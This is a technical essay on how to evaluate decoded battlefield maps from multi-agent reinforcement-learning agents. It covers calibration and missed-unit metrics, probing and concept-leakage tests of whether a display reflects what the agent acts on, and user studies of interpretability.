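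The hallucination penalty in the training objective, 3(1 − H)(H − Ĥ)², depends only on a unit's true health H and decoded health Ĥ, and it addresses only the lingering dead units:

| Mistake | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Dead unit shown at half health | 3 × 1 × 0.5² = 0.75 |
| Undamaged unit shown as dead | 3 × 0 × 1² = 0 |
| Live unit shown in the wrong place | No position term |

The ordinary picture error still counts all three mistakes, but the penalty does nothing more to discourage the second or third. Its bias towards low health could even make missing units more common. Sur and colleagues found that the penalty significantly reduced hallucinations without lowering the win rate, but they don't report how many live units disappeared from the map.

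Their hallucination score is also hard to relate to what an officer would see. It averages the predicted health of dead units, so a score of 0.1 could come from ten dead units each predicted to have 10% health, or from one predicted to have full health and nine predicted to have zero. In the first case, the screen would show all ten units or none, depending on the minimum health at which the display draws a symbol.

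### Ellipses that measure agreement

Sur and colleagues draw an ellipse around each unit on their maps to show uncertainty. Each agent predicts the unit's position, and the ellipse's size is the standard deviation of those predictions from east to west and north to south. Sur and colleagues interpret a small ellipse as both low uncertainty and high consensus, but agents can agree on a wrong position.

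The agents are especially likely to share mistakes because they run copies of one network and exchange messages to bring their estimates together. Suppose five agents place an unseen tank 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 kilometres east of a reference point. The standard deviation is about 63 metres, so the ellipse would barely be visible on a large map. If the tank has moved to 6 kilometres, the average estimate is wrong by 2 kilometres, almost 32 times the displayed uncertainty.

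Yu and colleagues had earlier suggested comparing maps across agents to quantify uncertainty. A large spread shows that at least some of the agents are wrong, but a small spread is weaker evidence that they are right. Separately trained networks would be better to compare, although they could still share errors from the same simulated battles.

### A calibration check

A stated uncertainty is *calibrated* if the actual errors are about as large as it implies. Ordinary accuracy scores don't test this because, as *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) points out, they take no account of the uncertainty that a system reports. Engineers who build tracking systems instead use the *normalised estimation error squared*, or NEES. For a single coordinate, the calculation is:

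NEES = (1/n) Σ (actual error / stated standard deviation)²

The result should be close to 1. A much higher value means that the ellipses are too small, and a much lower one means that they are too large. In this invented example, a tester freezes the map four times and compares the tank's displayed position with the simulator's record:

| Last sighting of the tank | Stated standard deviation | Actual error | Squared ratio |
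|---|---|---|---|
| Now in view | 50 m | 40 m | 0.64 |
| Now in view | 50 m | 60 m | 1.44 |
| 2 minutes ago | 100 m | 150 m | 2.25 |
| 10 minutes ago | 100 m | 400 m | 16.00 |

The NEES is 1.04 for the two cases where a drone can see the tank and 9.13 for the two where it cannot. The ellipses are about the right size in the first pair, but the errors in the second pair are roughly three times too large for them. A real test would need hundreds of cases, because a single bad one dominates an average of two.

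Conventional trackers can be overconfident too. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) describes a simulated system that tracks drones by the radio signals they reflect. Its transmitter and receiver are in different places. If the tracker used the usual range formula for a radar with both in one place, it would assume half the range error it should and rely too heavily on its range measurements.

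According to the 2015 paper, a common cause of overconfidence is an estimator that treats something it cannot observe as though new data had revealed it. Repeated messages about an unseen tank could have the same effect in StarCraft, because they narrow the spread among the agents without adding information about the tank. Sur and colleagues report no calibration check, so the ellipses could be too small by any factor.

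A well-calibrated map can still be too vague to use, for example if the ellipse around every tank is ten kilometres wide. The ellipses also cover only position, so an officer cannot tell from a small ellipse around a red symbol whether that unit is still alive.

### Measures for a command staff

Air defence staffs have dealt with similar problems for decades. The thesis *Performance metrics for correlation and tracking algorithms* lists missed tracks, extra tracks, and position and velocity errors as possible faults in an air picture. A US military task force defined standard measures in *Single Integrated Air Picture Attributes*, first published in 2001. The software Stone Soup now includes these measures. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, led its development with partners from the United States, Australia and other allies.

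The documentation *Track-to-truth metrics* defines *completeness* as the fraction of real objects that the system is tracking and *spuriousness* as the fraction of tracks that match no real object. In the TigerClaw example, two of the four red symbols were correct and one live unit was missing. If that was the only live unit missing, completeness was two out of three and spuriousness was two out of four. A mean squared error would not reveal that half the enemy symbols on the map were false.

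A developer who has to choose between two decoders may still want a single score. Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016), in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*, propose one that keeps the different mistakes visible. Its simplest form is:

score = sum of position errors + (c / 2) × (missed units + phantom units)

The metric counts position errors only for detected units, and c is the largest error at which a symbol still counts as a detection. With c set to 2 kilometres, a map with two detected units that are 0.2 and 0.4 kilometres off, one missed unit and two phantoms scores 3.6 kilometres, of which 0.6 comes from the position errors and 3 from the missed unit and the phantoms. When no real units were present, an older version of the metric gave a map with one phantom the same score as a map with ten.

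The new score charges the same amount for a missed unit as for a phantom, and a commander may not. For the vehicle behind the ridge, a missed tank could be fatal, while a phantom might only cause a detour. An artillery cell with little ammunition might worry more about phantoms. A staff should therefore see the two counts separately, along with position errors in metres:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Evidence from the StarCraft studies |
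|---|---|---|
| Missed units | Share of live enemy units absent from the map | One example in TigerClaw |
| Phantom units | Share of displayed enemy units that are dead or nonexistent | Average predicted health of dead units, and counts of false positives inside and outside the field of view |
| Position error by distance | Typical and near-worst error in metres, grouped by distance from the nearest friendly sensor | A remark that distant enemies in TigerClaw are inaccurate |
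| Position error by age | The same errors, grouped by time since the last sighting | None |
| Calibration | NEES, with the same groupings | None |

Grouping the errors by time since the last sighting would let an officer see when to stop relying on a symbol. A map might place tanks within 100 metres of their true position for the first minute after a sighting and be useless after ten minutes. A single average would overstate the error for recent sightings and understate it for old ones.

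Counts of missed units must include enemies that nobody expected. The StarCraft decoder has a fixed number of slots, so a TigerClaw decoder built for six red vehicles could not show a seventh, and the picture error would not reflect the omission.

Each measure also needs separate values under jamming and in new scenarios. Sur and colleagues list "communication denial (fog)" among the conditions they tested, but that test shortened the agents' sight range and did not block their messages. Their results for shorter sight and new starting positions are win rates, which don't show whether the map remained accurate. Yu and colleagues did measure map error on new layouts. They describe the maps as highly accurate on the training layout and the first two of three new ones, and found that lower map error went with higher win rates. That relationship may not hold elsewhere, since map error in Sur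 and colleagues' Withdrawing Attack rose during training while the policy improved.

An enemy might also alter data without blocking it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2023), Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues found that small disturbances to the inputs of an artificial commander trained on TigerClaw could sharply reduce its performance. Their agent had no decoded map, so the effect of such disturbances on a map is still unknown.

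### Checking without a simulator

NEES requires the true state, so it can be used only in simulations and in tests with an external validation system, as *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes. The counts of missed and phantom units have the same limitation. During operations, a staff can usually check only the positions of friendly units, because those units can report where they are. This is a poor substitute for checking the whole map. In the TigerClaw example, the friendly positions were accurate but those of distant enemies were not.

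A field exercise can provide much of the missing data about the true situation. Vehicles on both sides can carry satellite receivers that log their positions, and umpires can record the time of each simulated kill. After the exercise, analysts can compare these logs with the map that the staff saw. If the exercise includes jamming satellite navigation, the vehicles need another way to record their positions, because the jamming will disable their receivers as well as the agents' GPS.

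Movements recorded in one exercise can also be used for further tests. *Stone Soup* (2025), a tracking study named after the software it used, took the positions broadcast by real aircraft as ground truth, then simulated what several sensors would have detected, including false detections. An army could replay an exercise's logged movements in the same way, varying the weather, the jamming and the number of drones. The movements would be real, but the opposing force could not react to the changes.

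Exercises produce far fewer cases than simulators. If analysts check 60 independent enemy symbols and find no phantom, the true phantom rate could still be as high as about 5%. Sixty symbols from one afternoon would be even weaker evidence, because many would show the same vehicles a few minutes apart. An opposing force drawn from the same army may also move more predictably than a real enemy, and receivers on military vehicles don't record civilians.

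During operations, a staff can compare the map's predictions with later sensor reports. Just before a drone flies over a wood, the system records the tank's predicted position and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then divides the squared difference between the predicted and reported positions by the variance expected from the map and the sensor together. The result, called the *normalised innovation squared*, requires no ground truth. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) describes averaging it over a recent window of time, which could warn a staff that the map was becoming less reliable.

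This check covers only places where a sensor has detected something. If the drone searches the wood and finds nothing, there is no difference to calculate, so the system must log the search separately. A decoy that is marked as real on the map and that the drone also detects as real would pass the check.

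## Checking that the agent acts on what the display shows

Comparing a decoded map with a simulator's records shows whether the map's symbols are correct, but separate tests are needed to show whether the agent acts on them (faithfulness).

### Identical displays, different actions

Suppose an embedding contains two numbers, a and b. The decoder displays only a, which measures how exposed an enemy tank is on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy attacks if a + 2b exceeds 1 and withdraws otherwise.

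| a (displayed) | b (not displayed) | a + 2b | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 | Attack |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.2 | Withdraw |

The officer sees 0.8 both times and cannot tell why the agent attacked once and withdrew once. The hidden number might reflect ammunition, or a pattern in the training maps that nobody has named.

The display still gives some information. When b is 0.3, the agent attacks whenever a is above 0.4, and an officer who watched it for a week could learn that rule. When b is −0.3, the agent would attack only if a exceeded 1.6, which is off the scale, so it never attacks and the officer's rule fails without warning.

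The StarCraft system of Sur and colleagues could have the same problem. The hidden number could be in the policy's second memory, h_π, which the decoder never receives. It could also be in hₛ, the 64-number memory that both networks read, as a combination of numbers that barely affects the map. Sur and colleagues suggest that an operator who interprets the agents' communication might understand which features the swarm uses to make decisions, but they report no test of this. The system's high win rate in Air-Ground Recon shows that the policy uses something in the messages, but not necessarily what the map displays.

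### Control tasks for probes

A tester can begin with a probe, but a powerful one may score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this *control task*.

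A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. A probe that computes a simple weighted sum scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on parts of speech by only 0.1 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe has used something other than the property, though the property may still be present.

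The control should preserve any shortcut the probe could use. In StarCraft, units die as a battle goes on, so a probe for "tank alive" could do well from elapsed time alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a language model's hidden state will succeed. Position is a possible shortcut there, because states from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position in the chain. All 50 probes did better than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A StarCraft analyst could likewise shuffle the "alive" and "dead" labels among battles at the same time step.

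*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks mostly reward memorisation because they give each word a fixed random label, whereas in real grammar a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

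Even a highly selective probe shows only that the embedding contains a property, not that the agent uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of other sentences with up to 83% accuracy, against 50% by chance. It did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%.

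An army that builds an agent on a purchased image or language model should expect the same thing. A decoder might correctly display the markings on a truck because the model encodes them, even though the agent's policy never uses them.

### Removing a property

A tester can find out whether a property matters to a decision by removing it from the embedding and rerunning the rest of the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a simple probe to predict the property, deleted the directions in the embedding that the probe used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with about 94% of the time before the deletions.

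| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Always guessing the commonest label | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

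The last column is essential because removing anything from an embedding may do harm. Removing parts of speech did far more harm than removing random directions. Removing phrase starts did no harm, although a probe could find them 85% of the time. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no relation to the effect of removal.

The phrase-start result depended on the conditions. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Similarly, a property that seems irrelevant in one set of battles could matter in another.

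Removal can also take out too much. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the network back the true value of the removed property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for the grammatical links between words, so removing those links had also destroyed other information. This could be a serious problem for a small embedding. Even for a yes-or-no property, whether a word starts a phrase, removal from BERT took 36 directions, more than half of the 64 numbers in hₛ. A smaller network might need fewer.

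For the vehicle behind the ridge, the tester would remove "tank at the northern crossing" from hₛ and see whether the vehicle still reverses. If it does, h_π may contain a copy of this property, so the tester has to remove it from both memories. The method also removes only information that can be read out with a weighted sum, and a policy network can use more complicated patterns.

Removal, like a probe, works only for properties that someone thought to test. In the two-number example, setting b to 0 turns the attack into a withdrawal, but a tester who didn't suspect b would not try it. A tester could instead delete everything in the representation that doesn't affect the decoder's output. If the agent's actions stayed the same, the display would cover what the policy uses. This deletion is straightforward only when the decoder is close to a weighted sum.

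### Editing the embedding

Editing the agent's memory, hₛ, can test whether its action changes in the right direction when the display changes. The tester pauses a battle in which the tank is at the northern crossing, out of the vehicle's sight. A program then searches for the smallest change to hₛ that moves the tank to the southern crossing on the decoded map without changing any other symbol. The tester runs the policy on the edited memory and compares the resulting action with the policy's action in a battle where the tank really is in the south. In a simple version of this test, forcing a named concept to "in range" made the robots in the game of tag attempt more tags.

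The edited memory should resemble memories that occur in real battles. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, warn that setting messages to zero can make a network fail even if the messages contained nothing useful, because networks are sensitive to unusual inputs. Random edits of the same size give a baseline for this disruption.

The tester must also compare actions within each situation. Suppose that "tank north" makes the vehicle turn left on one road and right on another, while "tank south" does the reverse. Averaged over both roads, left and right turns are equally common after either message, so the message appears to have no effect. Lowe and colleagues avoid this error with a measure called the *causal influence of communication*. They hold the situation fixed, substitute each possible message, and record how the probabilities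 of the receiver's actions change.

*Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) used this measure on an agent with a decoder that could turn its internal beliefs into pictures, such as a view of the end of a corridor. The agent's policy was sensitive to the messages it received, which is a weaker result than showing that the agent went to the place in the picture.

An edit test can also succeed when the display is incomplete. With b at 0.3, changing a from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the total to 0.8, and the agent withdraws as expected. With b at −0.3, no change to a affects what the agent does. The tester should therefore make edits in many situations and report the share that the agent follows.

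### Predicting the action from the picture

To find out whether the display leaves out something important, a tester can train one model to predict the agent's actions from the decoded picture alone and another to predict them from the picture and the agent's full memory. The difference shows how much the picture is missing. In information theory, it is:

missing information = H(action | picture) − H(action | picture, memory)

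H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for an even choice between two actions and 0 when the action is certain. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses a formula of the same form to measure how much a network's estimates of named concepts reveal about its task beyond what the concepts' true values reveal.

In the two-number example, suppose a is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and b is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3. When a is at most 0.4, which happens 40% of the time, the agent always withdraws. The other 60% of the time, given what the display shows, the agent is equally likely to attack or withdraw. The average uncertainty about the agent's action is therefore 0.60 bits. Knowing b as well would reduce it to zero, so the display is missing 0.60 bits.

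The display helps predict whether the agent will attack or withdraw, reducing the uncertainty from 0.88 bits to 0.60, but accuracy alone doesn't show this. The best prediction from the display is right 70% of the time, and so is a model that always predicts withdrawal, because the agent withdraws in 70% of cases.

The predictor should receive only what the officer can see. A decoder might output a health of 0.801 when the agent is about to attack and 0.804 when it is about to withdraw. A computer could use that difference, but the officer sees 80% both times. The tester should round the values as the screen does and leave out any unit the screen doesn't show. Each agent also acts on its own direct observations, so for the test to be fair, the tester has to specify whether the officer can see those too.

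Good predictions still don't prove that the policy uses the picture. Suppose the agent withdraws when it runs low on ammunition, which usually happens late in a battle, when few enemies are left. A predictor could then infer the withdrawal from the number of enemies on the map. The tester can check for this with battles that break the usual pattern, such as one in which the agent has little ammunition but faces many enemies.

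### Agreement and signals without shared meaning

Agents can communicate successfully using features that people would not recognise. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt a game in which a sender picks one of 100 symbols to tell a receiver which of two photographs is the target. They measured how similar every pair of test photographs was in each agent's internal representations. These similarities had a correlation of 0.98 between successful senders and receivers, but only 0.33 between the agents and the image-recognition network that supplied their input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

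Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents trained on the original game still chose the right target 95% of the time. Agents trained on a version in which the two players saw different photographs of the same kinds of object did so 87% of the time. The agents had evidently learned to compare low-level features of the two inputs without needing to recognise the objects in the photographs.

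Unlike these agents, the StarCraft agents have an incentive to retain the facts shown on the map, because a decoder is trained on the true state. That incentive doesn't extend to anything outside the map. A staff also can't infer from the agents' agreement that the information they share corresponds to a human concept.

Lowe and colleagues found that agents' messages can look like communication even when the receiving agent usually ignores them. In their experiments, two agents could exchange symbols before choosing actions in a game whose payoffs changed every round. An agent's message helped to predict its own next action, but changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

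The correlation between an agent's messages and its actions persisted even when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before delivery. In the smallest games, the shared information was 0.198 (in bits or a similar unit), compared with 0.202 under normal delivery. It fell to 0.028 when each agent used separate networks for messages and actions. A shared network had separated situations by the action they called for, and the message layer reflected that separation by accident.

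Training makes the StarCraft messages preserve the sender's last action, so correctly decoding that action on a display is not evidence that any other agent responds to it. In TigerClaw, agents without messages won almost as often as agents with them under training conditions, so many of the decoded messages could be accurate but unused.

### Leakage through concept layers

Concept layers, which make the policy act on named numbers, can still have this problem, because a number labelled "range" can also carry other information that helps with the task. Researchers call this *leakage*. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among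 the concepts. The network can learn to encode that information in the value for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

They demonstrate the effect on a small artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is yes if either concept is true. When training gave little weight to getting the concepts right, the value for the first concept tracked the final answer more closely than it tracked the concept. Parisini and colleagues distinguish *concepts-task leakage*, which is extra information about the answer, from *interconcept leakage*, which is extra information about other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both for four designs, with 0 meaning no extra information:

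| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, one number per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM, a list of numbers per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM, a probabilistic version | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Each figure comes from one training run. ECBM has almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A system can therefore score low on leakage even when its displayed concepts play no part in its decisions, so an edit test is also necessary.

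Checking the accuracy of the concepts doesn't reveal leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a network that could hide the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two bird classifiers with 22 named concepts. One used only the concepts, and the other also used 500 unnamed numbers. They scored almost equally on recognising the concepts (93.90% and 93.65%), but the second identified 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for the first.

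### Whether joint training narrows the gap

Defenders of the StarCraft design can reply that its decoder and policy learn together from the same 64 numbers. With so little room, it may be easiest for the policy to use the tank position that the decoder needs anyway. An experiment by Ravichander and colleagues on an artificial task gives some support for this. When they reduced a network from 600 units to 10, its accuracy stayed about the same, but a probe became worse at finding a letter irrelevant to the task in the network's embedding.

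The StarCraft training objective has no term that penalises the policy for using information that the display does not show. Parisini and colleagues found that joint training with weak supervision of the concepts increased leakage, and the accidental signals in Lowe and colleagues' experiments came from a shared network. Map error rose while the Withdrawing Attack policy improved, which suggests that this policy depended little on an accurate map.

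Espinosa Zarlenga addresses the problem more directly by adding a term to the training loss. During training, a program overwrites the predicted concepts with their true values, and the term penalises the network if it then gives the wrong answer. Several designs that had ignored corrections began to respond to them, including the one with 500 unnamed numbers. For each kind of bird, he also compared that classifier's five most heavily weighted inputs with those of the classifier that used only concepts. An average of 4.31 out of five matched, compared with 2.01 without the extra term. Two training runs of the concept-only classifier matched each other on 4.45. These are image classifiers, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for agents that act over time.

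A direct test of joint training in StarCraft would compare two sets of agents with the same networks. One set would learn the map and the policy together. The other would learn the policy first, and a decoder would then learn to produce the map from the trained agents' memory. With equally accurate maps, joint training would have narrowed the gap if its map left out less information about the agents' actions and its policy followed more of the edits. The advantage would have to hold across several training runs and in battles that break the usual patterns. If only the map's accuracy improved, joint training would not have made the map a better account of the agents' decisions.

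### Compactness, usefulness and readability

Three properties of an embedding are in conflict here. It is compact if it retains little of the agent's input, useful if it retains what the agent needs to choose the right action, and readable if the display captures what matters for that choice. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws on *information bottleneck* theory, in which an embedding is *sufficient* if it keeps all the information about a chosen quantity and *minimal* if it keeps nothing else.

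Let O be the agent's input, Y the right action and C the quantities on the display, which a computer can calculate from O. I(O; Y) is the number of bits that O provides about Y. This information divides into a readable part and an unreadable remainder:

I(O; Y) = I(C; Y) + I(O; Y | C)

If the actions in the two-number example are the right ones, the display provides 0.28 of the 0.88 bits about the action, and b provides the other 0.60.

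The most compact embedding for the policy would contain only "attack" or "withdraw". The agent could act on it, but a decoder could not recover the tank's exposure from it. Training a map decoder forces the embedding to hold more than the policy needs, including accurate information that is irrelevant to the decision. A map can therefore show many facts that the policy ignores and still omit the one that matters to the decision.

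Usefulness and readability are compatible when the remainder, I(O; Y | C), is zero, because the displayed quantities then contain everything relevant to the action. Otherwise the designers have to give something up. They can restrict the policy to the displayed quantities and lose 0.60 bits, which may lead to lost battles. They can add b to the display, provided that someone can work out what it means and the officer has time to read it. Or they can let the policy use b and accept that the display only partly explains the action.

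Espinosa Zarlenga prefers a partial explanation to a large loss of accuracy, and notes that experts also explain their reasoning only partially. An officer might accept a partial explanation for a drone's choice of supply route but not for its choice of target. The display could at least mark actions it doesn't explain. When a is 0.8, a model given only the picture puts the probability of an attack at 50%, so the screen could warn that the attack depends on something it isn't showing. The warning wouldn't identify b, but the officer would know not to treat the tank's exposure as the whole reason.

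## Testing whether operators understand it

Sur and colleagues illustrate their "interpretable" picture with example maps from simulated battles, but they did not test it with operators. The maps therefore don't show whether an officer looking at one would notice that a tank covers the bridge or realise that the vehicle behind the ridge is about to reverse.

To test whether operators understand the representation, a tester needs participants who did not help build the system, questions with answers that can be checked, and a comparison group that does the same task with a different display. Without the comparison group, the tester could mistake an officer's existing knowledge for information learned from the display. For example, an officer who has studied the terrain may correctly guess where a tank is without looking at the screen.

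### Learning the agents' own code

Karten and colleagues tested their prototype tokens this way. They recruited 106 people through two online work platforms and removed 30 who did not finish or failed an attention check. The other 76 each played the lost-child game with a trained agent, 20 times as the child and 20 times as the searching parent. Half used prototype tokens and half used one-hot codes, and nobody told either group what any token meant.

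The screen showed the tokens as numbered points on a flat diagram. In the prototype group, points close together tended to stand for places close together. The one-hot group saw the same arrangement of points, but the experimenters shuffled the meanings for each participant. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the match between layout and meaning.

A participant playing the child chose one token to tell the agent where to look, then watched a replay of its search. A participant playing the parent saw one highlighted token and had to walk to the child within 20 steps. The table gives the average number of steps per game.

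| Games | Prototype tokens | One-hot codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 12.74 | 13.64 | p = .017 |
| Person sends, agent searches | 13.09 | 14.54 | p = .001, d = 0.83 |
| Agent sends, person searches | about 12.4 | about 12.7 | Not significant |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two codes were equally good, and d is the gap in standard deviations. The step counts in the last row are estimates from the other two rows, because each person played both roles equally often.

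Prototypes saved less than one step in a game of about 13 steps, and the gain was clear only when the person was sending. A commander reading a display is receiving, and the experiment found no significant difference for receivers. The gap of a third of a step could still be real but too small to detect with 76 people. Karten and colleagues suggest that people who receive a misleading token keep exploring, while the agent keeps following it. If so, the step count partly measures how well people recover from a message they misread.

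Participants also chose tokens faster with practice, and the senders' times fell more consistently with prototypes. The correlation between games played and decision time was −0.24 for the prototype group and −0.08 for the one-hot group. Karten and colleagues take this as a sign of faster learning with less mental effort, but they did not directly observe the teams' performance improving over the same games.

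The experiment had no group that used words and no group that played without messages. It measured steps, completed searches and decision times, so it didn't directly test whether participants could say what a token meant. The results show that one machine code was somewhat easier to use than another, but not how well people understood either.

### How often the agents should report

In their second experiment, Karten and colleagues recruited 142 participants, of whom 126 finished. Each drove one car across a junction with five to nine agent-driven cars that the participant could not see. So that people did not have to learn a code, a program that the researchers call a "ghost" agent translated the incoming tokens into probabilities that a car occupied each square, and the screen marked the likely squares with warning triangles. The ghost agent also handled the messages from the participant's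 car to the others.

The researchers varied how often the agents reported:

| Agents transmit | Crossings without a collision | Average progress | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 74.6% | 11.23 | 1.12 s |
| At half of the steps | 80.1% | 11.74 | 0.98 s |
| At 30% of the steps | 79.1% | 11.57 | 1.16 s |

Participants did best and decided fastest when the agents reported at half the steps. Karten and colleagues suggest that constant messages overload people, while very rare ones are hard to remember. They inferred mental workload from decision time alone, but a participant who had stopped reading the messages would also decide quickly. A command trial should therefore add a workload questionnaire or a small second task that people neglect when busy.

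The statistics overstate the evidence because they treat 2,408 crossings as independent, although 126 people made about 19 each and a careful driver tends to do well in all of them. If two crossings by the same person have a correlation of only 0.05, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + 18 × 0.05 = 1.9, or about half. The p-value for the success rates then rises from .026 to about .15 and is no longer significant.

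The triangles resemble a decoded battlefield map more than the numbered tokens do, because they show where other vehicles probably are. But every group had the triangles, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the translation helped. And since the ghost agent translated the tokens, the results can't show that anyone understood them.

### Rebuilding a target picture

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, test directly whether people can learn what the numbers in an embedding do. The participant sees two pictures, each decoded from a different embedding, and has a slider or similar control for every number behind the first one. The task is to change those numbers until the first picture matches the second:

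d(g(z), g(z′)) ≤ ε

Here g is the decoder, z is the embedding the participant controls, and z′ is the hidden embedding that produces the target. The function d measures the difference between the two pictures, and ε is the largest difference that counts as a match.

An officer using a battlefield decoder might have to move a tank from the northern crossing to the southern one. This takes seconds if one slider moves only the tank, but if every slider shifts several units at once, the officer has to work by trial and error. The StarCraft agents' memory has 64 numbers, so the screen would need 64 sliders, and nothing in the agents' training encourages each number to have a separate meaning.

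Ross and colleagues first tried the task on models that they knew to be easy or hard to understand. One easy model drew curves from five numbers: the slope and height of a line, and the size, frequency and starting point of a wave added to it. The hard model was an ordinary autoencoder that also used five numbers, but its training did not encourage each one to have a separate meaning. In large online experiments and small studies where people thought aloud, the task distinguished easy models from hard ones much more reliably than a simpler test in which participants looked at sample pictures and guessed the value of one hidden number.

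One reason for the difference may be that participants can't do the rebuilding task while ignoring the picture, whereas in a multiple-choice test they can guess if they are in a hurry. Ross and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which results from thinking aloud did not match those from ordinary use, where people could easily ignore the explanation on the screen. An officer who has to narrate her reasoning to an observer will probably study the uncertainty ellipse around a tank, but she may never look at it during a battle.

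A patient participant can finish the task without understanding the numbers, because the screen always shows the remaining difference. They can nudge each slider in turn and keep any change that reduces it. Ross and colleagues therefore record every movement, expecting people who understand the numbers to finish faster and more reliably. Even a perfect score would show only that a participant understands the decoder, and wouldn't show whether they understand the agent's policy.

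People can also benefit from an embedding they never see. *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 40 people tried to find ten target car wheels by repeatedly picking the closest of four suggestions. A program drew the suggestions from either a learned embedding of five numbers or the nine original design parameters. After 20 choices, the embedding produced the closer match for eight of the ten targets. Participants also chose slightly faster with it, averaging 5.47 seconds per choice instead of 5.82.

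Much of this advantage came from training the embedding only on the 30,502 designs, out of 2.45 million combinations, that passed Owaki and colleagues' engineering checks. In simulations, an embedding trained without those checks did worse than the original parameters. The participants only chose between pictures, so their success doesn't show whether they could have explained the five numbers. Similarly, a staff that does well by accepting an agent's suggestions may or may not understand the representation behind them. The researchers warn that an interface shouldn't imply that a number has a stable meaning unless training gave it one.

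### Predicting the agent's next action

An officer who understands an agent should often be able to predict what it will do next. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested this with 124 people who had not studied computer science or taken a course in AI. StarCraft II offers an estimated 10²⁶ possible actions, so they built a much simpler game in which the agent had to attack one of four quadrants. Every participant saw the same 14 decisions.

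Some participants saw only the game. Others also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the objects that most affect the agent's estimates. To make one, a program changes an object, for instance by removing a tank, and measures how far the estimates move. A third group saw *reward bars*, which split the agent's estimate for each action into its parts:

Q(action) = Q(enemy fort damaged) + Q(friendly fort damaged) + …

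The game's reward had six parts, and the agent chose the action with the highest estimated total. An officer who saw a long negative bar for friendly damage would know that the agent is holding back to protect its own side. The fourth group saw both kinds of explanation. The StarCraft agents of Sur and colleagues also choose the action with the highest estimated reward, so engineers could probably add similar bars to their display, but they would have to retrain the agents with separate rewards.

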